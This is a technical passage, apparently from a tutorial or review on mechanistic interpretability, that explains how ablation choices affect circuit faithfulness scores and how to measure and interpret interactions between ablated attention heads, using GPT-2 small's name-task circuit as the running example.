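Zero ablation did separate the groups, but the largest drop unexpectedly came from zeroing heads in a circuit for trivia questions. On the same benchmark, zeroing the reasoning heads reduced the small model's score from 66.2 to 59.0, and zeroing the original model's heads reduced it to 53.0. Zeroing the trivia heads reduced it to 0, as it did on the three other benchmarks. The trivia heads may be essential to everything the model does, or zeroing them may have broken the model in some general way. Park and colleagues interpret a large drop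 only as evidence that the model needs the heads when they are removed completely.

### Faithfulness

Researchers also test a whole circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how closely the remaining components reproduce the full model's performance. This closeness is called faithfulness. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside their 26-head circuit with its mean over the three-name sentences, and did the same to the circuit's own heads at positions where they had no assigned role. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of it.

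A circuit can score highly and still be incomplete. Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit without the Backup and Negative Name Movers. It came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit did.

Mean ablation can also define the circuit in the first place. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code with most weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a target loss with every other node frozen at its mean over the pretraining data. Their nodes were much smaller than attention heads, and included single neurons and single channels within a head.

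These circuits were about 16 times smaller than circuits from ordinary models with similar pretraining loss. Gao and colleagues also ran the opposite test, ablating only the few nodes in a circuit, and found that this severely damaged performance on its task.

Replacing activations with their mean over a broad distribution affects what a circuit has to contain. In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit includes one neuron that detects a quotation mark and another that indicates whether it is single or double. Every prompt in the task has an opening mark, so replacing the detector's activation at that mark with its average over those prompts would keep the detector active even if it were outside the circuit. An average over all kinds of code does not keep it active, so the circuit has to include the detector.

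Miller and colleagues measured how much faithfulness scores depend on such choices. They compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They then tested Wang and colleagues' circuit in several ways, and its scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%. A score below 0% means the circuit prefers the wrong name, and a score above 100% means it prefers the right name more strongly than the full model does.

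Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. Ablating the heads outside the circuit at every position, regardless of where each circuit head was supposed to act, also gave lower scores than the position-specific test.

Ablating individual connections between components, instead of whole heads, gave much higher scores. With connections ablated at specific positions, the median score was well over 100%. Miller and colleagues found this worrying because that version of the test matches Wang and colleagues' description of the circuit most closely.

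Wang and colleagues had used about seven sentences per template in their reference set. The score also rose steadily as Miller and colleagues averaged over more, and it was higher when they calculated a percentage for each prompt and then averaged the percentages, instead of averaging the logit differences first. Scores for individual prompts varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent. Such extremes can arise when the full model's logit difference, which is the denominator, is close to zero.

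Miller and colleagues argue that a circuit can be called optimal for a set of prompts only once the researcher has specified the ablation, because the ablation partly defines the task. They show this with a tiny transformer built to calculate what proportion of the letters so far are "x". One connection carries only the positions of the letters, which are the same for every input. The circuit needs this connection under zero ablation, which destroys the positional information, but not under resample ablation, which leaves it intact. Three search algorithms seemed to make mistakes when the researchers compared their results with the zero-ablation circuit, but all three recovered the resample-ablation circuit perfectly.

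This argument is convincing for information that is constant across the prompts. The researcher has to decide whether knowing the positions of the letters is part of counting them, or whether detecting that some name is repeated is part of the name task, because no experiment can settle such questions. The choice of replacement should follow from that decision.

Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation for researchers who want the name circuit to include the mechanism that determines that a name comes next. This advice is less convincing, because zero ablation also removes biases that have nothing to do with names. Replacing each head's output with its average over ordinary text would remove most of the expectation of a name while keeping the head's usual level of output. Researchers would also have to change the performance measure, because raising both names' logits equally doesn't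 change the logit difference.

Some of the variation is also unrelated to how the task is defined. An average over seven sentences is a noisier estimate of the same quantity than an average over a hundred. The 0% accuracy on the sports task came from inserting a different athlete's sport rather than from a stricter definition of the task. Researchers can reduce these problems by using larger reference sets and checking whether a result holds under more than one replacement. They also need to use the same replacement when comparing the drop from removing two heads together with the drops from removing each alone, because a change of method could look like an interaction between the heads.

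## When ablation effects add, and how to measure the difference when they do not

The interaction between two heads is the difference between the drop in score from ablating both and the sum of the drops from ablating each alone. The researcher uses the same prompts, score and replacement values for all three measurements. The interaction depends on what later components do with the heads' outputs, and also on how the researcher scores the model.

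### The definition and its sign

Let Y(S) be the model's average score with a set S of components ablated, and Y(∅) its score with nothing ablated. Then

D(S) = Y(∅) − Y(S)

I(A,B) = D(A,B) − D(A) − D(B)

Suppose removing head A reduces performance by 1.0 and removing head B reduces it by 0.5. If removing both reduces it by 1.5, the effects add and the interaction is zero. If the joint reduction is only 1.1, the interaction is −0.4 and the effects are sub-additive. If it is 2.0, the interaction is +0.5 and the effects are super-additive.

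The same quantity can be written as

I(A,B) = [D(A,B) − D(A)] − D(B)

The bracketed term is the drop from removing B when A is already gone. The interaction is then the change in B's effect when A is missing and, by symmetry, the change in A's effect when B is missing. A and B can also be groups of heads. For example, removing Name Mover 9.9 causes a drop of 0.29 in the intact model but 2.58 when the rest of the model is processing a sentence with three different names. The difference, about +2.28, is the interaction between this head and the rest of the model.

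Papers use different sign conventions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues list this value as −2.28 because they reverse the sign when comparing one component with the rest of the model. For pairs of heads, they use the convention given here.

A positive interaction does not always mean that one head can replace another. On the name task, removing S-Inhibition head 8.6 lowers the score by 1.21 and removing Negative Name Mover 10.7 raises it by 1.25, so the two effects should roughly cancel. Removing both lowers the score by about 0.60, an interaction of +0.63. Head 10.7 does only half as much harm when 8.6 is missing, so removing it then raises the score by only half as much.

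### When drops add exactly

Ablation effects are certain to add if both heads write straight to the last position, no later component reads what they write, and the final normalisation divides by the same number s in every run. The logit difference is then a linear function of the final vector z, apart from a constant:

logit difference = w · z / s

Here w is the difference between the two names' directions in the last matrix. If ablation replaces A's output a with a′ and B's output b with b′, the drops are

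D(A) = w · (a − a′) / s

D(B) = w · (b − b′) / s

D(A,B) = w · (a − a′ + b − b′) / s = D(A) + D(B)

The replacement values can be anything, as long as the joint run uses the same ones as the single runs.

No pair of heads in GPT-2 small strictly meets these conditions, because even the heads in the last layer feed that layer's MLP. A researcher can impose the conditions by changing only the final sum and holding the divisor fixed, but this measures only direct effects, which always add.

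Letting the divisor change is enough to create an interaction. Suppose the final vector has a part of size 6 that points towards the right answer, 3 from each head, and an unrelated part of size 8. Its length is then √(36 + 64) = 10. If normalisation divides by the length and the last matrix multiplies the answer part by 10, the logit difference is 6. Without one head, the answer part is 3, the length falls to 8.54, and the logit difference is 3.51. Removing either head alone therefore lowers the logit difference by 2.49, but removing both lowers it by 6, an interaction of +1.02. When one head is removed, the smaller divisor offsets part of the loss, but when both are removed, the answer part is zero whatever the divisor.

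*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this rescaling matters on the name task by rerunning the ablated model with every normalisation divisor held at its value from the intact run. The backup heads, whose effects grow when the Name Movers are missing, kept about 80% of that growth, so rescaling contributes to the interaction in this case, but most of the interaction has another source.

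A later head that reads an earlier head's output also breaks additivity, even if everything is linear. Take a model without MLPs and hold all attention weights fixed. Suppose the earlier head, A, contributes 1 to the logit difference directly. The later head, B, contributes 1 independently of A and another 0.5 by copying A's output. Removing either head lowers the logit difference by 1.5, and removing both lowers it by 2.5. The interaction is 2.5 − (1.5 + 1.5) = −0.5, because each single-head drop includes the 0.5 that depends on both heads.

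Olsson and colleagues warned in 2022 that when a model has MLPs, the effects of ablating different heads on in-context learning need not add up. In one of their examples, an MLP normally uses two heads but works reasonably well with either. Removing one head then does little damage, but removing both could do a lot.

Ablation effects add almost perfectly in some artificial transformers. Tracr compiles short programs into transformer weights and stores different variables in separate directions of the residual stream. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested 129 compiled programs and found that in 99 of them, every interaction between a component and the rest of the model was smaller than 0.00001. Researchers often use compiled models to test methods for finding circuits, so a method can do well on those tests even if it does not account for interactions.

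### Joint drops of three or more heads

For three heads, the joint drop expands into seven terms:

D(A,B,C) = D(A) + D(B) + D(C) + I(A,B) + I(A,C) + I(B,C) + I(A,B,C)

The last term is whatever the single drops and the pairs leave unexplained. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove the general version. The joint drop of any set is the sum of its members' single drops plus one interaction for every subset of two or more members. The interaction of a subset T is

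I(T) = sum over all subsets R of T of (−1)^(|T| − |R|) × D(R)

where |T| is the number of heads in T. The proof counts how often each smaller ablation appears when all the interactions are added up. It appears equally often with a plus and a minus sign, so everything cancels except the joint drop.

The expansion is exact for any model because each interaction is defined as the remainder after the smaller ones. It does not explain why an interaction arises or guarantee that larger subsets matter less. Suppose any one of three heads, A, B and C, is enough for a task. Removing one or two of them does not reduce performance, so all the single drops and pair interactions are zero. The whole effect is in I(A,B,C), and a researcher who tested only single heads and pairs would miss it.

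A set of n heads has n single-head drops, n(n − 1)/2 pairs and 2^n − n − 1 interactions among two or more heads. The 26 heads of the name circuit have 325 pairs and about 67 million interactions. All 144 heads of GPT-2 small have 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 2 × 10^43 interactions.

Nobody can measure every interaction among the heads, but a researcher can often measure a useful sum of them. Gong and colleagues prove that removing a set S of heads changes another head's effect by the sum of all the interactions that link that head to members of S. For the three Name Movers and one other head, there are seven such interactions: three pairs, three triples and one set of four. Calculating their sum takes only four scores: with nothing removed, with the other head removed, with the Name Movers removed, and with all four heads removed. The researcher learns the total but not how it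 divides among the seven interactions.

### Curvature

The sign of an interaction is easiest to predict when two heads feed the same later component. Suppose A contributes a and B contributes b to that component's input u, and the score depends on u through a smooth function f. Removing A lowers the input by a, so

D(A) = f(u) − f(u − a)

This is the average slope of f between u − a and u, multiplied by a. If B is already missing, removing A lowers the input from u − b to u − a − b instead, so the relevant slope is further down the curve. The interaction is the difference between the two drops:

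I(A,B) = f(u − a) + f(u − b) − f(u − a − b) − f(u)

Slopes differ only where the curve bends, and the second derivative f″ measures the bending. Integrating it over both contributions gives

I(A,B) = −a × b × (average of f″ between u − a − b and u)

where the average is over all combinations of partly removing A and partly removing B.

When both heads raise the input to f, the interaction is positive if f is saturating (flattening out, so f″ < 0) and negative if f is accelerating (f″ > 0). The interaction's sign reverses if one head raises the input and the other lowers it.

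The table shows five functions applied to the same two heads, each of which adds 1 to an input that would otherwise be 0. The last two functions have a corner instead of a smooth bend but behave the same way.

| Function | Score with both heads | With one head | With neither | Drop for each head alone | Joint drop | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: u | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
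| Accelerating: u² | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | −2 |
| Saturating: u/(1 + u) | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.67 | +0.33 |
| Capped at 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Zero until u passes 1, then u − 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Either head is enough with the cap, but both are needed with the threshold. The heads write the same thing in every row, so this difference comes from the component that reads them, and comparing the heads' outputs would not show whether they are redundant or jointly necessary.

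Real heads write vectors, but a similar rule holds for two heads in the same layer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove it for one component and everything that bypasses it. The size of the interaction is at most the product of the sizes of the two changes and the greatest curvature of the later computation over the range that the four runs span. A small change to either part therefore keeps the interaction small.

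Their measurements fit this. They compared the effect of removing each head from the intact model with the effect of restoring it to a model running on another sentence. If effects were additive, the two would be equal. On a task where the two sentences differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two rankings of GPT-2 small's heads had a correlation of 0.996. On the name task, the correlation was 0.919 when the other sentence swapped the names and 0.509 when the other sentence had three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with three unrelated names was only 0.15.

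Taking the replacement activations from a very similar sentence makes the effects closer to additive, but partly because the ablation removes less, as it does for the induction heads when the names are swapped.

If the curvature were constant, halving both changes would cut the interaction to a quarter. Weakening two components instead of removing them can therefore make them look more independent than they are.

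Interactions also arise outside language models and between parts smaller than a head. Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Structure is not mechanism*, found a super-additive interaction between two rows of MLP weights in DNABERT-2, a model of DNA sequences.

When components are in different layers, ablating the earlier one also changes the later one's output. Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, shows that the interaction is still minus an average second derivative, now taken as the experimenter gradually turns off both components. But the derivative depends on how the first ablation travels through every layer in between, so Khemais expects no simple rule to predict the interaction's sign from the score drops caused by ablating each component alone. In one test on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, removing a head and removing an MLP each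 lowered the score, but the interaction was −0.117, so two positive drops do not guarantee a positive interaction.

### Interactions that come from the score

The final score is itself a function of the logits, and if that function bends, it creates interactions of its own. Suppose the logit difference is 4 and two heads contribute 2 each, with no interaction between them. If the model had only two names to choose from, the probability of the right name would be

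probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit difference))

The probability is about 0.98 with both heads, 0.88 with one and 0.50 with neither. Removing either head alone lowers it by 0.10, but removing both lowers it by 0.48. The interaction is +0.28 in probability, although it is zero in logits.

Now suppose the logit difference is 1 and each head contributes 3. The probability falls from 0.73 to 0.12 when one head is missing and to 0.01 when both are. Removing either head alone lowers the probability by 0.61 and removing both lowers it by 0.72, an interaction of −0.50, although the effects on the logit difference again add exactly.

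| Intact logit difference | Contribution of each head | Each head's drop in probability | Joint drop in probability | Interaction in logits | Interaction in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0 | +0.28 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0 | −0.50 |

In the first case, the model starts near the ceiling, where it can lose much of its lead without losing much probability. In the second case, the first ablation takes the probability close to the floor. Any score with a floor has this problem, because the joint drop cannot exceed the intact score minus the floor. If the two single drops add up to more than that, the interaction must be negative, whatever the heads do.

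Accuracy is even less sensitive near the ceiling, because it counts only whether the right answer ranks first. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports the effect of zeroing four first-layer heads in a model with an accuracy of 84.3%. Zeroing them one at a time lowered accuracy by 1.2, 3.6, 7.1 and 24.7 percentage points, a total of 36.6. Zeroing all four together lowered it by 69.2 points, to 15.1%. The heads may back each other up, but zeroing each one alone might also have reduced the right answer's lead without often changing which answer ranked first. Zeroing all 16 heads in the layer left an accuracy of 12.9%, so zeroing the four had already brought accuracy close to its floor, and the accuracy figures cannot show how much further the logits moved.

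The same caution applies to scores that give the share of an ability destroyed. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) measures how much better a model predicts a block of random tokens when the block is repeated. In four models, removing five induction heads and separately removing the rest of a larger group destroyed shares of this gain that added up to well over the share destroyed by removing the whole group. The paper describes the parts as overlapping heavily. That may be right, but the shares can fail to add even when the effects on the logits do. If removing one part destroyed 60% of an ability and removing the other destroyed 80%, the shares would add up to 140%, but removing both could destroy little more than 100%.

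Logit differences have no such floor or ceiling, so they are better for studying how heads combine. Probability and accuracy are better for measuring how much an ablation changes the model's predictions.

### Why removing every head can do less damage

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a large interaction in the logit difference itself. On 1,000 name-completion sentences, they separately ablated the 26 circuit heads, the other 118, and all 144. As before, they replaced each ablated head's output with its output on a matching sentence with three different names.

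| Heads ablated | Drop in logit difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|
| The 26 circuit heads | 4.75 ± 0.14 |
| The other 118 heads | 1.44 ± 0.08 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 ± 0.15 |

The separate drops add up to 6.19, but the joint drop is 3.68, so the interaction is about −2.52. Ablating all the heads does less damage than ablating the circuit alone. This was true of 860 of the 1,000 sentences, so a few extreme cases do not explain the average. Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that Shi and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 2024 when they removed connections instead of heads.

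We can explain this result by working out what the fully ablated model predicts. Both sentences end with the same word at the same position, so if every head's output there comes from the three-name sentence, every MLP there also receives the same input as it would on that sentence. The ablated model's prediction is therefore exactly the intact model's prediction for the three-name sentence. That sentence normally contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so the logit difference between these names should be close to zero when averaged over many sentences. The intact logit difference must then be about 3.7.

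Ablating only the circuit lowers the logit difference by 4.75, to about −1.1, so the model now gives "John" a higher logit than the correct name. The 118 remaining heads are still processing the original sentence, and without the circuit their combined effect favours the wrong name. Also replacing their outputs raises the logit difference by 1.08, whereas replacing them with the circuit intact lowers it by 1.44. The difference between these two effects is the interaction of −2.52.

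The experiment does not show why the remaining heads favour "John". Some of them may raise the score of any name in the sentence, which would favour "John" because it appears twice. Or they may respond badly to a residual stream that combines information from two different sentences. In either case, the negative interaction does not mean that the circuit and the other heads are steps in one chain. It also does not come from a floor at zero, because the logit difference went below zero.

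### Measuring an interaction

Measuring the interaction between two components requires four scores, one with neither ablated, one with each ablated alone, and one with both ablated. All four runs should use the same prompts. In resample ablation, a head's replacement output should also come from the same other sentence whether the head is ablated alone or jointly. Otherwise, differences between the replacement sentences add noise to the measured interaction.

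Researchers should calculate the interaction for each prompt and then put a confidence interval on the average. Combining the intervals of the separate drops can give a very different interval. In the experiment on all 144 heads, the three drops have intervals of ±0.14, ±0.08 and ±0.15. If the drops were independent, the interval for the interaction would be about ±0.22. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report ±0.08, because much of the variation between sentences affects all the runs and cancels. The individual values are also worth plotting, since positive interactions on some prompts can cancel negative ones on others in the average.

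A ratio helps to compare interactions of different sizes. Khemais divides the size of the interaction by the total size of the single drops:

|I(A,B)| / (|D(A)| + |D(B)|)

This ratio was 0.07, 0.12 and 0.33 on three name prompts for a head and an MLP in Qwen, and 0.41 for the circuit and the other heads of GPT-2 small. The ratio ignores the sign of the interaction, so researchers need to report the interaction as well. It also becomes very large when both single drops are close to zero, as with two perfect backups. Dividing the joint drop by the sum of the single drops is more common but less reliable, because a helpful head and a harmful one can make that sum close to zero even when both have large effects.

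Another useful check is whether the interaction persists when the score or replacement changes. If it appears in probabilities but not in logits, it comes from the score. If it disappears when the normalisation divisors are held fixed, it comes from rescaling. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared two replacements on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the model should choose an ending above 32. With mean ablation, removing MLP 1 alone lowered the score by 0.374, removing MLP 2 alone lowered it by 0.517, and removing both lowered it by 1.107, an interaction of +0.216. With resample ablation, the interaction was +0.194. For all six pairs among the first four MLPs, the interaction had the same sign under both methods, although one fell by about a third, from +0.134 to +0.087.

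Testing every pair of heads in GPT-2 small takes 10,296 joint runs for each prompt. Even if no pair interacted, about 515 of the 95% intervals would be expected to exclude zero by chance. The largest measured interactions will also tend to be overestimates, because chance helped put them at the top. Researchers can use one set of prompts to choose the pairs and another to measure them.

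## Two ablations that break the same downstream step

When a later step needs both of two heads, which is called a serial dependency or AND relation, ablating either head damages the step. Ablating the other head as well then does less further damage than it would in the intact model, because part of the damage has already happened. The drop from ablating both heads is therefore smaller than the sum of the drops from ablating each one alone.

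### A step that multiplies two inputs

Attention heads create such dependencies because they multiply the information at each position by an attention weight. On the name task, an S-Inhibition head copies information that steers the Name Movers away from "John" only if it attends to the second "John" and if earlier heads have marked that name as repeated.

Suppose a step of this kind contributes

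y = 10 × a × b

to the score, where a and b measure how much of each required input arrives. Both are 1 in the intact model. Ablating head A lowers a to 0.4, and ablating head B lowers b to 0.5. Neither input falls to zero, because other heads supply some of it.

| Heads ablated | a | b | y | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 10 | |
| A | 0.4 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| A and B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2 | 8 |

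The single drops add up to 11, which is more than the step contributes in total, so they cannot be separate shares of it. The joint drop is 8, so the interaction is −3. Ablating B halves whatever the step is contributing. In the intact model that is a drop of 5, but with A already ablated the step contributes only 4, so the drop is 2.

More generally, let the step be worth K, and suppose that ablating A removes a fraction p of a and ablating B removes a fraction q of b. Then

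D(A) = Kp

D(B) = Kq

D(A,B) = K(p + q − pq)

I(A,B) = −Kpq

In the example, the overlap is 10 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 3. If ablating A stops the step completely, p is 1 and the joint drop equals D(A), so ablating B as well makes no difference. If each ablation alone stops the step completely, both single drops are 10 and the joint drop is also 10, half their sum.

If n heads are each essential to the step, ablating any one of them causes a drop of K, and so does ablating all of them together. The single drops sum to nK, so the ratio of the joint drop to the sum is 1/n. Weaker ablations bring the ratio closer to 1. For example, if each of three ablations removes 10% of a different input, the joint drop is 27.1% of K and the sum is 30%, a ratio of 0.90.

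The ratio cannot fall below 1/n unless removing more heads sometimes helps. If it never helps, the joint drop is at least as large as the largest single drop, which is at least the average single drop. So if two heads have a ratio below 1/2, removing both did less damage than removing one of them alone.

### Dividing the overlap between the heads

The joint drop of 8 divides differently depending on which head goes first.

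| Order of removal | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 6 | 2 |
| B, then A | 3 | 5 |
| Average of the two (Shapley value) | 4.5 | 3.5 |

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among its members by averaging each member's contribution over every possible order of joining. With two heads, each head's Shapley value equals its single drop plus half the interaction, so it is smaller than the single drop by half of the overlap.

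The share of the head removed first is its ordinary drop, which is how much y falls when only that head is ablated from the intact model. The share of the head removed last is what it still contributes when the other is missing. This is also how much y rises if that head is restored after both have been ablated. For example, restoring A raises y from 2 to 5, a gain of 3.

Shapley values are useful when researchers need shares that add up to the joint drop. But no single ablation of A produces a drop of 4.5, and the even split is a convention, because the overlap of 3 depends equally on both heads. The 26 heads of the name circuit can be ablated in about 4 × 10^26 orders, so researchers would have to estimate the averages from a random sample of orders.

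### Serial pairs on the name task

In the name circuit, the S-Inhibition heads depend in this way on the Duplicate Token and Induction heads. Wang and colleagues found that altering the position signal in those earlier heads had at least 88% of the effect of altering it in the S-Inhibition heads, so the two effects add up to at least 188% of the S-Inhibition effect. Altering both at once should have little more than 100% of that effect, because once the experimenter replaces an S-Inhibition head's output, that output no longer depends on the earlier heads.

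Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the effect of ablating each of the four S-Inhibition heads together with each of the nine heads that detect the repeated name or help detect it. All 36 interactions were negative, and every 95% confidence interval excluded zero. The last column of the table is the sum of the four interactions in each row.

| Earlier head | Drop alone | With 7.3 | With 7.9 | With 8.6 | With 8.10 | Sum |
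|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token 2.2 | 0.06 | −0.004 | −0.012 | −0.031 | −0.013 | −0.06 |
| Previous Token 4.11 | 0.45 | −0.037 | −0.127 | −0.252 | −0.079 | −0.50 |
| Duplicate Token 0.1 | 0.18 | −0.012 | −0.049 | −0.050 | −0.036 | −0.15 |
| Duplicate Token 0.10 | 0.17 | −0.043 | −0.051 | −0.060 | −0.027 | −0.18 |
| Duplicate Token 3.0 | 0.54 | −0.064 | −0.099 | −0.167 | −0.116 | −0.45 |
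| Induction 5.5 | 1.08 | −0.067 | −0.240 | −0.503 | −0.203 | −1.01 |
| Induction 5.8 | 0.11 | −0.046 | −0.072 | −0.087 | −0.018 | −0.22 |
| Induction 5.9 | 0.38 | −0.023 | −0.099 | −0.162 | −0.118 | −0.40 |
| Induction 6.9 | 0.44 | −0.025 | −0.131 | −0.295 | −0.069 | −0.52 |

The largest overlap is between heads 5.5 and 8.6. Removing each head separately causes drops that add up to 2.30, but removing both together causes a drop of 1.79. Once 8.6 is removed, removing 5.5 causes a drop of 0.58 instead of 1.08. Removing 5.5 still has an effect because the other three S-Inhibition heads continue to carry its signal.

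The sums suggest that the S-Inhibition heads carry most of what the earlier heads contribute. If an earlier head affected the answer only through these four heads, and each carried a separate share of its effect, then removing one of the four would eliminate that share. The four interactions would then add up to minus the earlier head's drop. For eight of the nine earlier heads, the sum is between 81% and 117% of the drop in size. For head 5.8 it is about twice the drop, so the shares cannot be completely separate. Ablating all four S-Inhibition heads together and then each earlier head would directly test how much of the earlier heads' contribution passes through these four.

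A single product does not fit these figures. If it did, K in the formula above, which equals D(A) × D(B) divided by the size of the overlap, would be the same for every pair that shares the step. For head 5.5, K is 2.6 with 8.6, 4.5 with 7.9, 5.1 with 8.10 and 8.2 with 7.3. The last three values exceed the whole logit difference, which is about 3.7. The heads therefore seem to form several partly separate routes, with 5.5 relying on 8.6 much more than on 7.3.

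### Previous Token and Induction heads

The overlap should be especially clear in the induction mechanism, because an Induction head's output should be of little use without the information a Previous Token head stores.

None of the 36 pairs combines a Previous Token head with an Induction head, but we can predict the result for one such pair from the drops measured for single heads. Removing head 4.11 causes a drop of 0.45 and removing head 5.5 causes a drop of 1.08, a total of 1.53. If 4.11 affected the answer only through 5.5, removing both would cause a drop of 1.08. If it worked partly through the other three Induction heads, the joint drop should usually be between 1.08 and 1.53.

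*Spectral Probe-Circuits* reports the nearest published experiment, which used other models. The experiment tested whether a model can continue a sequence of synthetic tokens that it has already seen once. In Pythia 1B, removing eight previous-token heads reduced accuracy from 4.05% to zero, while removing matched random heads gave 4.40%. Removing a non-overlapping set of induction heads also brought accuracy close to zero. The two drops therefore add up to about twice the model's original accuracy.

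This is consistent with a serial dependency but is weak evidence for one. Accuracy cannot fall below zero, so the joint drop would have to be about half the sum even if the two sets of heads had unrelated functions. In another model, OLMoE 1B-7B, removing previous-token heads lowered accuracy from 4.80% to 0.30%, but removing random heads lowered it to 1.30%. Much of the drop from removing previous-token heads may therefore have come from general damage to the model.

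### Why single ablations cannot predict the joint effect

In the product example, the single drops were 6 and 5. The formula

y = 10a + 10b − 10

gives the same two drops, but its joint drop is 11 instead of 8. It differs from 10ab by 10 × (1 − a) × (1 − b), which is zero whenever either input has its intact value. Ablating one head at a time always leaves one input intact, so no number of such experiments could tell the two formulas apart.

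*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) extends this argument to a head that feeds a later head. Activation patching, like resample ablation, replaces a component's output with its output on another prompt. When a researcher patches the earlier head, the later head recomputes its output. If that output changes in proportion to the earlier head's, the two outputs move together along a line. When the researcher patches the later head, the earlier head's output stays intact, so only the later head's output changes, along a second line. The experiments cover only these two lines, and a formula can match the model perfectly on both while being wrong everywhere else.

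The number of undetermined combinations of coefficients grows with the number of heads. A cubic formula in two variables has 10 coefficients, and measurements along the two lines can determine only 7 independent combinations of them, which leaves 30% undetermined. With five heads, 71.4% remain undetermined.

Real connections are not perfectly straight, so patching one head at a time in a trained model gives some information about joint effects, but much less than patching two together. Kadu and colleagues examined 185 runs on pairs of attention layers in GPT-2 small and two larger Qwen models. In 171 of these, the interaction predicted from the connection was more than ten times larger, in mean square, under joint patching than under single patching.

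### Holding the later head's output fixed

Kadu and colleagues propose a test with four scores. Let Y(u,v) be the logit difference when an earlier head's output is u and a later head's output is v. Write u₀ and v₀ for the intact outputs and u₁ and v₁ for the replacements. The test calculates

T = Y(u₁,v₁) − Y(u₁,v₀) − Y(u₀,v₁) + Y(u₀,v₀)

If T is zero, replacing the later head's output has the same effect whether or not the experimenter has also replaced the earlier head's output.

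This looks like the ordinary interaction with the sign reversed, but the run with only the earlier head replaced is different. In an ordinary ablation, the later head responds to its altered input and produces a new output. In the four-point test, the experimenter forces it to keep v₀. Comparing the two kinds of run gives

I = −T − M

where M is the amount by which the score improves when the earlier head is ablated and the experimenter restores the later head's intact output. M measures the damage that the earlier ablation does by changing what the later head outputs. T measures any change in how the rest of the model uses that output.

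In the product example, neither head feeds the other, and a later component multiplies their signals. T is 2 − 4 − 5 + 10 = 3 and M is zero, so the whole overlap arises in how the outputs are used. Now suppose that head B copies A's signal to the answer, adding 10 to the score. Ablating A leaves B copying only 4, so the score drops by 6. Ablating B lowers the score by 10, and so does ablating both. The interaction is 10 − (6 + 10) = −6. Restoring B's intact output raises the score from 4 to 10, so M is 6. T is zero, so the whole overlap arises in what B outputs.

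Kadu and colleagues paired the four S-Inhibition heads with the three Name Movers in GPT-2 small. For each usable pair and prompt, they tried 256 combinations of replacement outputs. When they held the Name Mover's output fixed, changing the S-Inhibition head had little effect on that output's contribution. In the median run, the root-mean-square shift over the 256 combinations was 2.62% of the contribution's usual size, or about 0.007 logits. The largest deviation for any single combination was 17.4% of the typical effect in the median run.

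They then repeated the test on 24 new prompts, after registering the analysis and their thresholds for a small effect. The results met both thresholds in all eight sentence templates. A comparison with heads that have no known role in the task was inconclusive, because most of those effects were too close to the computation's rounding error. Kadu and colleagues therefore still describe the overall result as exploratory.

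Single-patch data could not have given this answer. When Kadu and colleagues fitted a cubic formula to that data and used it to predict T, the typical error was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for predicting zero.

If ablating an S-Inhibition head and a Name Mover together produces an overlap, the result suggests that the overlap arises mainly in the Name Mover's output. This fits the mechanism Wang and colleagues described. Without the S-Inhibition signal, a Name Mover attends more to "John" and less to "Mary", so removing it reduces performance less. The four-point test does not measure this change in output because it prevents the change.

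The near-additivity also applies only to changing one S-Inhibition head at a time. Changing the whole rest of the model raised the effect of Name Mover 9.9 from 0.29 to 2.58, so the way the model uses a Name Mover's output can still depend strongly on the combination of other components.

The same test would be useful for heads 5.5 and 8.6. If their whole overlap of 0.50 arises in the output of 8.6, holding that output at its intact value while ablating 5.5 should reduce the drop from 1.08 to about 0.58.

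### Other causes of sub-additivity

If ablating either of two heads breaks the same downstream step, ablating both should lower the score by less than the sum of the separate drops. A smaller joint drop does not prove that the heads share a step, though, because it can also occur when the score reaches a floor or when removing one head disrupts the whole model. In the case of general disruption, ablating any other head may have less effect, even if that head does an unrelated job.

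Neither explanation fits the S-Inhibition pairs well. Logit differences have no minimum, and removing 8.6 and 5.5 together still leaves about half of the original value. If removing 8.6 just weakened the whole model, the other heads should lose similar fractions of their effects, but Duplicate Token head 3.0 loses 31% and Induction head 6.9 loses 67%. Wang and colleagues also have separate evidence that the earlier heads feed the S-Inhibition heads, from experiments that altered only the information passing between them.

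The sign of an interaction can also hide a dependency. Earlier researchers had described the first four MLPs in the year-completion task as a chain in which each relies on those before it, except that MLP 2 does not rely on MLP 1. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found the expected negative interactions between MLP 0 and each of the other three, from −0.286 to −0.391. But the interaction between MLPs 2 and 3 was +0.134, even though MLP 3 relies on MLP 2 in the earlier description. Their explanation is that MLP 2 also partly compensates for MLP 3. Two components can depend on each other in one respect and overlap in another, and the interaction measures only the net effect.

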